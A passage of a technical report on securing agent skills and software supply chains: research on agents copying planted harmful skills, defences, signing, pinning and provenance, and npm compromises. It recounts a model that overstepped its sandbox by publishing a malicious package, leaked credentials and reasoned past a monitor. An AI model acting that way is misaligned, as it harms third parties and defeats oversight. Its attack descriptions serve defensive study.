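Mao and colleagues reduced the harm by checking each skill twice, once when the agent writes it and again when a later task retrieves it. On OpenClaw, harm in the new session fell from 21.3% to 4.0%. The agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.3% to 40.7%, because the check had removed steps it still needed. A gentler version of the check brought completion back to 52.0%, with harm at 5.3%. *TRUSS* (2026) describes a related approach that revises a new skill before storing it, using violations that occur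 while the skill runs.

Existing scanners may not cover this route at all. Lin and colleagues tried 40 attacks on Hermes and report that the harmful content persisted in all 40, while the scanner supplied with Hermes blocked 2.5% of them. The figures are slightly inconsistent, since a blocked attack shouldn't persist, but either way the scanner was nearly useless against skills the agent wrote for itself.

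### Copying from a planted skill

In these experiments the harmful idea came from the task, but it can also come from another skill. Wu and colleagues studied what happens when an attacker publishes a harmful skill and an agent reads it as an example while writing something of its own.

Researchers gave a coding agent a library of 232 harmless helper programs, called skills, and added eight harmful ones. The agent then worked on 153 real software problems from GitHub, writing a reusable skill for each. It could read the retrieved skills but not run them by name, so the harmful code could do damage only if the agent wrote it into a new skill. The researchers ran everything in a sealed environment with fake passwords.

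All six models copied harmful code into skills they wrote themselves, in 20.3% to 41.8% of the tasks. Each model produced between 31 and 64 new harmful skills from eight planted ones. Nearly every copy ran and contacted the researchers' stand-in for an attacker's server.

The search doesn't depend on the model, and it returned at least one planted skill in 78.4% of tasks. Once a planted skill was in context, GPT-OSS-120B copied the harmful code 25.9% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 53.3% of the time. Multiplying these rates by 78.4% gives the overall rates of 20.3% and 41.8%.

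The team's method of detecting copies also produced hits in a control run where the planted skills contained nothing harmful, from 0.7% of tasks for GPT-OSS to 13.7% for DeepSeek. Subtracting these rates still leaves a large effect of 18 to 32 percentage points, but the control results weaken one of the paper's claims. Wu and colleagues report that DeepSeek copied from a plainer version of the planted skills in 11.1% of tasks, and take this as a sign that such copying is ordinary behaviour for these agents. That rate is no higher than DeepSeek's 13.7% in the control run.

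The rate also depended on the choice of tasks. The 153 problems all mention programming tools, which suited the planted skills. On the full set of 500 problems, DeepSeek's rate was 25.8%. DeepSeek copied at comparable rates inside Claude Code and OpenHands, so the effect was not limited to the simple research agent.

If this happened at Alpha, the usual checks on the planted skill would come too late. Alpha's agent would never have run that skill, and the harmful code would already be in invoice-reader, under a name that the agent chose. So a list of known bad names would not help Beta. In the experiment, such a list caught none of 275 infected copies, even though it included every planted skill's name. An ordinary code scanner caught 85% of the copies, but only 7% after the researchers made a small change to the harmful code.

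### When copies spread and when they die out

An infected copy goes into the library, where the search can return it for another task and the agent can copy from it again. Wu and colleagues tested whether this copying could continue without the attacker. They ran the 153 tasks, removed the eight planted skills, and ran five more rounds. Before each round, they replaced half of the library with skills the agent had just written.

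Three of the six models stayed infected. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the share of tasks that produced an infected skill rose to 68%, about twice its starting level. By then, removing every planted skill from a registry would have had no effect, because the agent had written all the remaining copies itself.

To explain this, the researchers borrowed a model from the study of epidemics. It treats each infected skill as a patient and asks how many new infections it causes in one round:

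ρ = c × q × φ

Here q is the number of times the search returns a given infected skill in a round, c is the chance that the agent copies the harmful code once that skill is returned, and φ is the share of newly written skills that enter the next round's library. If a library starts with Z₀ infected skills, the expected number in the model after t rounds is Z₀ × ρᵗ.

Suppose a library starts with ten infected skills. If the search returns each of them five times a round, the agent copies the code 40% of the time, and 80% of new skills survive, then ρ = 0.4 × 5 × 0.8 = 1.6. Each infected skill leaves 1.6 successors on average, so the model predicts about 105 infected skills after five rounds.

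Now suppose the agent copies only 20% of the time. That halves ρ to 0.8, and the expected number of copies after five rounds is about three. After twenty rounds, there is at most a 12% chance that any are left. Halving q from 5 to 2.5 has the same effect. The copies tend to die out once the product of the factors falls below 1, so neither factor has to reach zero. Above 1, they can still die out by luck, especially if there are only a few.

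The table compares the model's predictions with what happened after the researchers removed the planted skills. A growth figure of 1 means no change from round to round.

| Model | Tasks with an infected skill, planted skills present | Predicted growth per round | Observed growth per round | Result after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 36.6% | 7.33 | 1.15 | Rose to 68% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.5% | 4.44 | 1.04 | Rose to 29.4% |
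| Devstral Small 2 | 37.3% | 6.55 | 0.98 | Held roughly steady |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 1.30 | 0.87 | Fell by half |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.3% | 1.78 | 0.50 | Almost disappeared |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.8% | 5.51 | 0.46 | Almost disappeared |

The formula was a poor forecast. It predicted growth for all six models, but only two showed it. Wu and colleagues describe the overestimate as roughly tenfold, but it ranges from about 1.5 to 12 times in their figures. The main problem is how they measured q. They added one infected skill at a time to the original library and counted how often the search returned it, whereas in the real rounds many skills competed for the same five places in the search results.

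DeepSeek copied more readily than any other model, yet its infection collapsed. Its new skills were specialised, and once the planted ones were gone, the search never returned an infected copy in 765 opportunities. Qwen3 and Gemma 4 wrote general-purpose helpers that kept matching new tasks. As in the formula, spread needs both copying and retrieval, which suggests where a defence could act. Unfortunately, this also means that the most reusable skills, which an operator would most like to share, are the best carriers.

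### An added instruction and a quarantine

Wu and colleagues' first defence lowers c, the chance of copying. The operator adds four lines to the agent's standing instructions, telling it to treat suspicious content in retrieved skills as untrusted and not to reproduce it. In the main test, this cut the rate of infected skills to 1.8% or less for every model. The highest rate in any test was 6.7%, one task out of 15 for one model.

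With the instruction added, the agents completed about as many tasks as before, with no statistically significant loss, though they copied less from harmless helpers, by up to 11.7 percentage points. The instruction works only if the model obeys it. The same researchers designed both the attack and the instruction, and although they tried modified attacks, an outsider may find one they didn't think of. The instruction also protects Alpha only if Alpha has installed it, and Beta can't tell whether it has by looking at invoice-reader.

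The second defence reduces q, the number of retrievals, to nearly zero for infected copies by dividing the library in two. A curator, who may be a person or a separate service, signs each skill that the search is allowed to return. Everything the agent writes goes into a quarantine that the search can't reach. An infected copy may stay there indefinitely, but the agent will never read it as an example for another skill. Hermes does nearly the opposite by keeping downloaded skills and its own in one folder.

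Wu and colleagues prove that this stops the spread whatever the model does, as long as the agent cannot access the curator's key or get the curator to sign its work. The proof also requires that stored skills enter the agent's context only through the search. An error log or memory note that quoted a quarantined skill would violate that condition.

The quarantine removes much of the benefit of having a library, because the agent can't build on its new skills until the curator has released them. Somebody also has to review those skills, and an agent that writes a tool for every task, as in the experiment, could produce 153 for review in a single round. Once the curator starts releasing skills, the mathematical guarantee no longer applies, and safety depends on how often the curator makes a mistake. The quarantine also does nothing about a harmful skill that the curator signed in error at the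 start, and only prevents the agent's copies from adding to the damage.

### The package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded

In all of these experiments, the agent was careless or somebody had misled it. An agent can also knowingly publish harmful code. Anthropic described such a case in September 2026, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Its model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the registry that supplies the two libraries invoice-reader needs.

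During a security exercise, a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The model registered a PyPI account with a disposable email address and published three versions of a package. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to get into a real security company's database.

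In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic at first took this at face value and treated the incident as closer to an operational failure. The company changed its assessment after rerunning the model from various points in the record with altered evidence. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now calls the behaviour misaligned, citing recklessness in pursuing the task and biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue.

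This case is very different from an agent sabotaging an invoice reader. The exercise called for an attack, and the model was running without the security safeguards that Anthropic ships with its released models. It never tried to hide its actions, and it pursued only the goal it had been given. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

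Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this serious, so an operator can't assume that its model's developer has ruled it out. Anthropic later tested a new type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact. The monitor missed this incident because it classified the setting as simulated based on that reasoning. For anyone installing software that an agent wrote, the agent's explanation of its work is therefore weak evidence that the software is safe.

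### What the operator's signature covers

Suppose Alpha signs invoice-reader and Beta verifies the signature. The skill could still be harmful in at least three ways. The agent that wrote it may have been careless, leaving out a check on file paths or naming a package that doesn't exist. It may have been deceived into copying a few lines from a planted skill that sends each invoice to a stranger. Or it may have been misaligned and included something harmful because that helped it finish its task. Alpha's signature would be equally valid in every case. If Alpha's publishing system signs whatever the agent produces, no person has approved the skill.

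A human developer's signature has the same limits, but Beta can at least draw on the developer's record. Relying on an agent's record is harder because Alpha can switch to a different model overnight and keep publishing from the same account with the same key. Copying rates in Wu and colleagues' experiment differed by a factor of two between models, and Anthropic's simulated exercise showed a similar gap between versions of Claude. Even with the same model, an agent may write worse skills after its library picks up an infected one, and Beta couldn't tell this from Alpha's year of good releases.

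Beta would also need different evidence for each problem. Careful testing has a fair chance of exposing a missing check. For copied code, a record of which skills the agent read while writing would help, because Beta could then trace invoice-reader back to a planted skill that somebody discovers months later. Misalignment is the hardest of the three, because the agent may have written the description, the tests and the account of its own work. Beta therefore needs at least some evidence from a source that the agent did not control.

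## Hashes, version pins and signatures

Beta can learn from Alpha's signature whether the invoice-reader folder on its disk is the one Alpha released, provided that somebody checks the installed files. In 2026, four of the most widely used coding agents turned out not to check them. Even with that check, Beta can't tell from the signature whether the agent that wrote invoice-reader was careless, deceived or misaligned.

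### One signature for a whole folder

If Alpha signed only the script in invoice-reader, anyone could still change the instructions. Signing each file separately leaves a gap too, because somebody could put the signed script from one release beside the signed instructions from another, or drop a file, and every signature would still be valid. The usual method is therefore to sign a list of all the files' hashes. For invoice-reader, the list might look like this (the hashes are invented and shortened):

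```
SKILL.md                        9c41...e07b
references/invoice-fields.md    27d8...51aa
scripts/read_invoice.py         b3f0...8c96
```

Beta's runtime can then check its copy in four steps:

1. It verifies the signature on the list, using Alpha's public key.
2. It hashes each file in its own copy and compares the result with the list.
3. It confirms that no listed file is missing.
4. It confirms that the folder contains nothing that is absent from the list.

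The fourth step is the easiest to leave out, but an added file can do harm even if the signed files are unchanged. For example, Python looks for libraries in a script's own folder first, so read_invoice.py could load an extra file there instead of the intended library. A check that includes the fourth step is called strict.

NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes how NVIDIA signs its own skills. It uses OpenSSF Model Signing, a format from the Open Source Security Foundation that can cover a whole tree of folders with one signature. The signature is stored in a separate file, skill.oms.sig, at the top level of the skill's folder and covers everything else in the folder. To check it, a user needs the folder, the signature file and NVIDIA's certificate, which ties a public key to a name.

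The instructions tell users to download that certificate from the same GitHub repository that hosts the skills. An intruder who took over the repository could replace the skills, signatures and certificate together, and the signatures would still verify for anyone who then downloaded all three. Beta should fetch a publisher's certificate once, confirm it through another channel and keep its own copy.

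NVIDIA recommends strict verification for production releases, but the sample commands in its blog post about the scheme include an option to ignore unsigned files, so a developer who copies them gets the weaker check. The option is useful because a strict check also rejects harmless files that often appear in folders, such as the hidden ones macOS creates. Beta can avoid most of these rejections by verifying a fresh copy and then making it read-only.

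NVIDIA signs each skill last, after it has been scanned and its skill card written. The card is a file in the skill's folder, so the signature covers it, and nobody can later delete a listed risk without invalidating the signature. But the signature doesn't guarantee that the card's statements are true. The documentation states, "Signing does not prove a skill is safe."

### Pins and signatures do different jobs

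Beta could also record the hash of the folder it approved and refuse any folder with a different hash. This version pin is stricter than a signature check, which accepts every folder Alpha has signed, including an old release with a known flaw. Pinning to a version number such as "1.0.0" is much weaker, because Alpha, or a thief with Alpha's account, can publish different files under the same number.

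TechRadar described cloned skills that attackers published in harmless form and later made malicious. A hash pin would have protected anyone who installed a clone before the change, because the new version would have had a different hash and the runtime would have rejected it. A signature would not have helped, because the attackers, as the publishers, could have signed both versions.

If Beta copies the pinned hash from the registry page that offers the download, an intruder who can replace the download can probably replace the hash too. It is safer for Beta to compute the hash from the copy its reviewers read. Pinning also delays security fixes, because a pinned skill doesn't receive them until somebody at Beta reviews the new version and updates the pin.

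### Short-lived certificates and public logs

Signing has long required a private key that its owner must keep secret for years. If a thief copies the key, everything signed with it becomes suspect, and if the owner loses it, releases stop. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) gives this burden as the reason most teams don't sign their software.

Sigstore, a free public signing service, replaces the long-lived key with a login. Suppose Alpha releases its skills through an automated job on GitHub. The job gets a token from GitHub that identifies its repository and workflow, and presents the token to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio. Fulcio issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that ties a signing key to that identity. The job signs invoice-reader, records the signature and certificate in a public log named Rekor, and deletes the private key.

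The certificate has expired by the time Beta checks the signature, but Beta only needs to confirm that the signing happened during the few minutes the certificate was valid. The log entry records when the signing happened.

Beta must also check whose certificate it is. Anyone with a suitable account can get one in their own name, so a stranger's fake invoice-reader can have a valid Sigstore signature. Beta has to know beforehand which repository and workflow Alpha uses, and reject signatures from any other. Red Hat builds this check into its own verifier.

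A log of this kind is useful only if its operator can't secretly rewrite it. The log program hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash represents the entire log. Changing an old entry would change that final hash, so other parties that have already recorded it could detect the change. To confirm that invoice-reader's entry is in a log of a million entries, Beta needs only about 20 other hashes to recompute the final hash, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million.

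Alpha can also monitor the log for signatures in its name that it didn't make. A company with a stolen traditional key has no way to do this. The log won't prevent a forgery, and Alpha will find one only if somebody checks the log.

Sigstore's short-lived certificates make a stolen signing key useless within minutes, whereas a thief with a traditional key can keep signing until the owner notices. But a thief who gets into Alpha's GitHub account, or who can change the release workflow, can still get a genuine certificate from Fulcio. So can Alpha's own agent, if it has permission to edit the repository and start a release. Operators who adopt Sigstore should therefore restrict who can start a release as carefully as they once guarded the key.

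### Whose name goes on an agent's work

A person who writes a program can sign it as its author, but a skill written by an agent has no obvious signer. The signature could come from the company that made the model, the agent that wrote the files, the operator, or someone who reviewed the result.

Red Hat ran into a version of this problem with agent cards, the documents that describe agents to each other. Its Rossoctl software manages agents on a cluster of machines and gives each running agent a cryptographic identity. Rossoctl verified the identity of the agent presenting a card before trusting the card, but it had no evidence of where the card had come from. An attacker who broke into the storage where the cards were kept could have substituted one that redirected traffic or contained poisoned tool definitions. The identity check would still have passed because the agent presenting the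 card was genuine.

Red Hat's solution was to add a Sigstore signature from the automated pipeline that builds the card, along with a record of the source repository and the exact commit (a saved state of the code). The runtime check shows that the card matches the agent presenting it, while the build signature shows that a known pipeline produced the card. Red Hat acknowledges that neither shows the agent has the capabilities listed on the card.

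In audit mode, Rossoctl records cards that fail the Sigstore check but doesn't block them. With enforcement on, it blocks cards with a bad Sigstore signature but still accepts cards without one, so that older agents keep working. An intruder who can replace a card can presumably also remove its signature, leaving only the runtime check, which missed the swap in the first place. Accepting cards without a signature is sensible while signing is being introduced, but it shouldn't be permanent. Beta could avoid the problem by setting a rule for each publisher. Once Alpha has started signing, Beta would reject any unsigned folder presented as Alpha's.

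The table below compares the four possible signers of a skill that an agent wrote. In the last column, "key" includes a login that can be used to obtain one.

| Signer | What a valid signature proves | What a stolen key would allow |
|---|---|---|
| The model's maker | Text came from this maker's model | Passing off any text as the model's output, for every operator that uses it |
| The agent instance | This particular agent approved the files | Signing as that one agent until the operator cancels its identity |
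| The operator | The operator's release process issued this folder | Publishing anything under the operator's name |
| A reviewer | The reviewer approved exactly these contents | Marking unreviewed skills as approved |

The model maker's signature would be the least useful to Beta, because the same model can write a good or harmful skill depending on its context, and the maker doesn't know what Alpha's agent later did with the text.

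A signature from the agent instance would help with tracing. If Alpha found an infected skill in its agent's library, it could look up everything that agent had signed since the infection and withdraw it. But if the agent can use its signing key freely, an attacker doesn't need to steal the key, because a successful prompt injection can make the agent sign whatever the attacker wants.

The operator's signature gives Beta a company to hold responsible, which a model's or agent instance's signature cannot. The reviewer's signature is the only one that implies someone examined the contents. Its value depends on how good the reviewer is and whether the author agent could influence the result. A reviewing agent that runs the same model as the author may miss the same problems. The curator in Wu and colleagues' quarantined library signs as a reviewer.

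Beta would do best to require signatures from both the operator and a reviewer, with keys kept in separate systems. An attacker who took over Alpha's release process would still lack the reviewer's signature. One company can fill both roles, as NVIDIA does when it scans and then signs its own skills, but a single break-in may then let an attacker forge both signatures.

### Four coding agents that didn't check the pin

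Coding agents install plugins, which can contain skills and settings for tools. Many plugins come from Git repositories, and Git identifies each commit by a 40-character hash. A plugin marketplace can review one commit and pin the plugin to its hash. The agent is then supposed to install only that commit.

In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* showed that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI all requested a plugin's pinned commit but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the agent install different code while the pin still appeared to be in force. The user didn't have to click on anything, and the malicious code would run with the agent's full access to files and company systems.

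The attacker must control the repository, but the attack works even if the marketplace is honest. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) lists three ways to get that control: a plugin author can turn hostile, a thief can steal a maintainer's account, or the repository can change hands. In a separate investigation, AIR reported that 925 skills had been hijacked through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents.

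AIR sells security products for agents, so it has an interest in making the flaw sound dramatic. It calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the agent ecosystem, though that seems inconsistent with the attacks on ClawHub months earlier. The flaw is real, and two of the four vendors have patched it.

The company found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June. Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.179, released on 16 June, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. Google confirmed in August that it would not patch Gemini CLI, which it is retiring. Microsoft had shipped no fix for Copilot by 21 September (Constantin, 2026, *Plugin4Shell*), and six days later Digital Matters found no sign of one in Copilot's change notes. GitHub's documentation for Copilot's command-line version describes a pinned install as immune to later changes of this sort.

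Some users may not know that they need to update. Anthropic's release notes for 2.1.179 list nine changes but omit this fix, whereas OpenAI's notes mention the new check. Digital Matters also found no entry for the flaw in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Many companies use tools that rely on that list to find outdated software, and those tools can't flag this flaw if it isn't listed.

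To fix this, the agent only needs to compare the commit on disk with the pinned one after fetching a plugin, and stop if they differ. A marketplace can't do this check because the substitution happens on the user's machine, after the marketplace has done its part.

Beta's runtime should therefore hash the installed folder itself and compare the result with the hash that Beta stored at approval, rather than accept an installer's report that it installed the pinned version. This catches a swapped folder no matter how the swap was made. Verifying Alpha's signature on the installed folder would also catch the swap if the attacker had access only to the repository. It would miss the swap if the attacker also had Alpha's key, or if Alpha had turned hostile, because the replacement would have a valid signature.

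### Instructions fetched from outside the folder

Even a hash that Beta checks correctly covers only the files in the folder, not the web pages they send agents to. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) describes a June 2026 demonstration by the company AIR, which built a fake skill, got it into a popular marketplace and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement. The skill contained no malicious code, but it sent agents to an outside web page that AIR controlled. Every scanner AIR tried rated the skill safe. AIR changed the page after the skill had passed its checks.

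The skill's folder was the same before and after the change. Its hash would have matched, and so would any signature on it.

Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, examined the traces the experiment left on GitHub and found the skill's main file still available in September. He points out that its text reads like competent work, since an honest author writing for a new and fast-changing product would also send the agent to the latest documentation. The fault was in the address, which led to AIR's site instead of the product's, and a reviewer who didn't know the correct address would have had little chance of noticing.

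By AIR's own count, the skill reached about 26,000 agents, and the company later said it had "seized control" of them. According to Constantin, the payload was deliberately harmless and collected only the user's email address. That still shows that the agents acted on text no reviewer had seen. An attacker could have used the same opening to do much more harm, but the experiment doesn't show how many of the agents would have followed an openly harmful instruction.

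The placeholder addresses in Ahmed's report showed that an attacker does not have to plan this in advance. Tools have the same weakness, and Red Hat (2026) warns that pinning an MCP server's address does not keep its responses from changing.

Beta can extend the hash to cover some outside content. If invoice-reader relied on a web page that explained unusual field labels, Alpha could save the page in the references folder, where the signature would cover it. A file too large to include could stay online if the skill listed the file's expected hash and the runtime checked each download against it.

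Neither method works for content that is meant to change, such as today's exchange rates. For such content, Beta has to limit which addresses the skill may contact and make sure that the agent treats the responses as data, not instructions. The second requirement is the problem of prompt injection.

### Tying the review to the copy that runs

Most registries do not ensure that an agent loads the version that the reviewers read. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents SIGIL, a system designed to close this gap. It consists of a registry whose records nobody can alter without detection, a committee of auditors, and a loader that every skill must pass through before it reaches the model.

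When Alpha submits invoice-reader, the registry gives it an identifier:

skill_id = H(content ‖ developer ‖ previous version ‖ timestamp)

H is a hash function, and ‖ joins items end to end. If Alpha changes one character of the skill, the identifier changes, so approval of the old files can't carry over to the new ones. Users keep the approved version while the update goes through a new audit. Alpha also submits a permission manifest, which declares the tools and data the skill needs.

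At least five auditors then have to take on the job, in the researchers' example settings. Each one puts down a deposit, examines the skill by any method and votes "safe" or "unsafe", or abstains. Votes carry weight according to each auditor's reputation, which starts at 100 and can reach 1,000:

SafeScore = (reputation of auditors voting safe) ÷ (reputation of all auditors who didn't abstain)

The skill passes if the score is at least 0.6. Suppose five auditors have reputations of 500, 300, 200, 100 and 100, and only the first two vote "safe". The score is 800 ÷ 1,200, or about 0.67, so invoice-reader passes even though three of the five auditors thought it unsafe. Votes are weighted by reputation so that an attacker can't win by registering many new auditors, but the weighting also lets a few veterans overrule everyone else.

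Auditors who vote with the outcome earn a fee, and those who vote against it immediately lose twice the base fee. If an approved skill later proves malicious, the auditors who approved it lose reputation and part of their deposits, some of which goes to those who voted "unsafe". Shen and colleagues conclude from a game-theoretic analysis that honest auditing is the best strategy.

Auditors still face some pressure to conform. A newcomer can earn at most a tenth of the base fee for agreeing with the majority and loses twenty times as much for dissenting. An auditor who alone spots a subtle flaw pays immediately and is compensated only if somebody later proves them right. The researchers acknowledge that the compensation may not cover the loss, so they add a reputation bonus.

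The loader enforces the committee's decision. The model can choose which skill to load, but it cannot control whether the loader checks it. For a public skill, the loader takes the text directly from the registry. Companies can also keep a private skill on their own machines and register only its hash. The loader then hashes the local file each time and refuses to load it if the result differs from the registered hash. This comparison was missing in Plugin4Shell.

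The loader also compares the permission manifest with what the user has allowed. If a task uses several skills, only the permissions they all declare are available by default. For example, if invoice-reader declares reading files and running a script, and a second skill declares reading files and sending mail, the two together may read files but need the user's explicit approval to run the script or send mail. This rule would have interrupted the leak of bank details to the outside accountant, since the user would have had to approve the email. It would also interrupt plenty of legitimate work, and people who see many approval requests may start approving them without reading them.

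Shen and colleagues tested SIGIL against six kinds of attack, using 1,079 skills collected from public sources. The loader stopped every case of local tampering, as a hash comparison should. Results were a little lower for the other attacks, where the defence depends on the judgement of people and programs. The system was 97.6% accurate on skills with harmful content and 95.1% accurate on skills that changed after approval, and it blocked 90.2% of attacks that combined several skills. The cryptography guarantees that the agent loads what the committee approved, but the committee can still approve a harmful skill by mistake.

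The registry was built on four storage systems, two of them blockchains, and the average time to query it and load a skill ranged from 51.7 to 157.6 milliseconds. Speed therefore isn't much of an obstacle for an agent that spends several seconds on each step.

SIGIL assumes that honest auditors hold most of the reputation at all times, and it reports stable accuracy with 20% to 40% of the auditors colluding. But an honest majority overall doesn't ensure an honest majority on each small committee. Suppose 30% of a large pool of auditors are colluding, all have equal reputations, and five are chosen at random for an audit. There is about a 16% chance that at least three of the five are colluders, which is enough to approve a malicious skill. With fifteen auditors and the same 60% threshold, the chance falls to about 1.5%. The real risk could be higher than either figure, because auditors in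 SIGIL volunteer for jobs and colluders would volunteer to audit their own skill. The later penalties are meant to make this unprofitable, but an attacker who expects to empty Beta's payment account may accept losing a deposit.

The design also requires that skills reach the model only through the loader. Today's agents can usually open any file they have permission to read, including a SKILL.md in a stranger's project, and its text then enters the model's context without passing through a loader. Beta would therefore have to restrict its agent's ordinary file access too. If an approved skill tells the agent to consult a web page, as in AIR's experiment, the registry's hash covers the page's address but not its contents. The auditors would have to notice the link and reject it, or the permission check would have to stop the agent from following it.

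## Provenance records of how a skill was made

Alpha's signature shows Beta who released invoice-reader, but not how the folder was made. A provenance record is supposed to document how it was made. In five attacks between May and September 2026, attackers released nearly 200 malicious package versions with valid provenance, and no one has shown that the records were inaccurate.

### What a record contains

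Provenance records for software commonly use in-toto, a framework that sets the layout of a signed statement. SLSA, the industry framework that grades such records, specifies what a statement about a build has to contain. A simplified one for invoice-reader might look like this (the values are invented):

```
_type:          in-toto statement, version 1
subject:        invoice-reader-1.0.0.zip, hash 5be2...90d4
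predicateType:  SLSA provenance, version 1
predicate:
  builder:      GitHub-hosted machine
  repository:   company-alpha/skills
  workflow:     release.yml
  branch:       main
  commit:       e81c...7f3a
```

Every in-toto statement has the same four outer fields. The first gives the layout version. The subject identifies the package by its hash, so the record applies to one exact archive. The predicate type names the kind of claim, and the predicate holds the claim itself. A test result or a code review can use the same wrapper with a different predicate.

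Beta would verify the statement's signature, compare the archive's hash with the one in the subject, and compare the predicate with what it expects from Alpha. As with Sigstore signatures, the last comparison is essential because a stranger can get a valid record for a fake skill he made.

A record like this covers very little of the work of making a skill. The build of invoice-reader only compresses a folder, so the record links a ZIP file to a commit in Alpha's repository. The SLSA specification defines source as something that people wrote or reviewed directly, and it traces provenance back no further than that. Alpha's agent did its work before the commit, so the record doesn't cover it.

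### Level 2 and Level 3

SLSA grades builds from 0 to 3.

| Build level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A record of the build exists, possibly unsigned | Catches mistakes, but is easy to forge |
| 2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from each other and from the signing key | Tampering during the build |

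The specification calls a customer of the build service a tenant. The tenant decides which steps the build runs. The control plane is the part of the service that starts each build and writes the record, and tenants aren't supposed to be able to influence it.

At Level 2, the service needs some safeguard against tenants who tamper with the record, but the specification sets no minimum strength for it. According to the specification, forging a Level 2 record takes a deliberate attack, though the attack may be easy. Level 2 still stops an impostor without access to Alpha's repository, because he can't get the service to name that repository in his record.

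Level 3 is designed for builds that may be running hostile code. The build steps must not be able to reach the signing key, since code that could reach it could sign any record. The control plane must generate or verify the record's fields, with a few exceptions such as the hash of the output. Even within the same project, one build must not be able to alter another, leave anything behind for the next one, or put false entries into a cache that another build uses.

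A level covers a single build. Invoice-reader could reach Level 3 while the two PyPI packages it relies on have no provenance at all.

### The TanStack compromise

TanStack is a family of popular open-source JavaScript libraries published on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. On 11 May 2026, between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, two per package. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), the attacker did this through the project's real release workflow without changing the workflow file.

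InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) summarises the project's account. A day earlier, the attacker had copied a TanStack repository and used the copy to propose a harmless-looking change. An automated job ran the proposed code with the project's privileges before anyone had accepted the change. That code left tampered files in a cache that the project's jobs share to save time.

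Maintainers later accepted unrelated changes, which started the release job. The job loaded the tampered files and ran the attacker's code. That code took the short-lived token that identified the job to outside services and used it to publish the packages, bypassing the job's own publishing step, so the attacker did not need to steal an npm password or token.

The malware stole cloud and GitHub credentials from machines that installed it and tried to infect other packages that its victims maintained. The attack spread to more than 170 packages, some under the names of Mistral AI and UiPath. Grafana Labs, which the attack also reached, found that the damage was limited to its GitHub environment (Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026)).

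Outside researchers noticed the malicious packages within about 20 minutes. TanStack acknowledged that discovery could have taken far longer if the malware hadn't accidentally broken some tests.

All 84 versions had valid attestations with the correct repository, workflow and branch. A consumer who checked every field against its expected value would have accepted them all.

### The SLSA project's reply

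Several reports said the packages had valid Level 3 attestations. The SLSA project replied that the signatures were valid but the level was wrong. Npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, and the attack broke three of the Level 3 rules: one job poisoned another's cache, the attacker's code persisted between jobs, and the build steps could access the identity used for signing. A Level 3 service would have blocked this method of attack.

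The mistake is easy to make because the attestation doesn't include a level, so Beta has to find out which level the named builder meets. On GitHub, a project can currently reach Level 3 by running its build through a shared workflow that someone else wrote. As the SLSA project notes, this moves the trust to whoever controls the shared workflow.

GitHub has since closed the path through the cache, which addresses one of the three broken rules. Under a change described in GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), jobs that outsiders can start may still read the main branch's shared cache but can no longer write to it.

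The SLSA project also concedes that some problems remain at every level. Level 3 shows that the service faithfully turned the source into a package, but this doesn't help if the source is malicious. Once an attacker's code is running inside a trusted job, the record can accurately describe a build that nobody intended. "No amount of policy on the resulting attestation recovers from that," the project writes. SLSA also doesn't cover the unsafe job that first ran the attacker's code.

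The best warning sign was that both release runs failed, yet new packages appeared on npm while they were running. An alert for that combination would have caught the attack within minutes, but standard SLSA tools don't check whether a run succeeded.

### Later attacks with valid provenance

On 1 June, an attacker published 96 malicious versions of 32 Red Hat packages, three of them for MCP servers. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud "Miasma"* compares the provenance record of one malicious version with that of the clean version before it. Both listed the same repository and workflow, but the malicious version came from a temporary branch with a random-looking name instead of the main branch. Npm never checked the branch, and its verification command reported the malicious versions as verified. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) traces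 the attack to a GitHub account compromised through a malicious editor extension.

On 14 July, five malicious versions of AsyncAPI packages appeared within about ninety minutes. Microsoft (2026) found that the packages' attestations accurately identified the repositories, workflows and commits, although nobody at the project had authorised the commits. The attacker had pushed them from the project's automation account, asyncapi-bot. Someone had demonstrated the underlying weakness in April, and a proposed fix was still awaiting review when the attack happened.

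In late August, attackers released ten malicious versions of a code generator, again all with valid provenance (Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026)).

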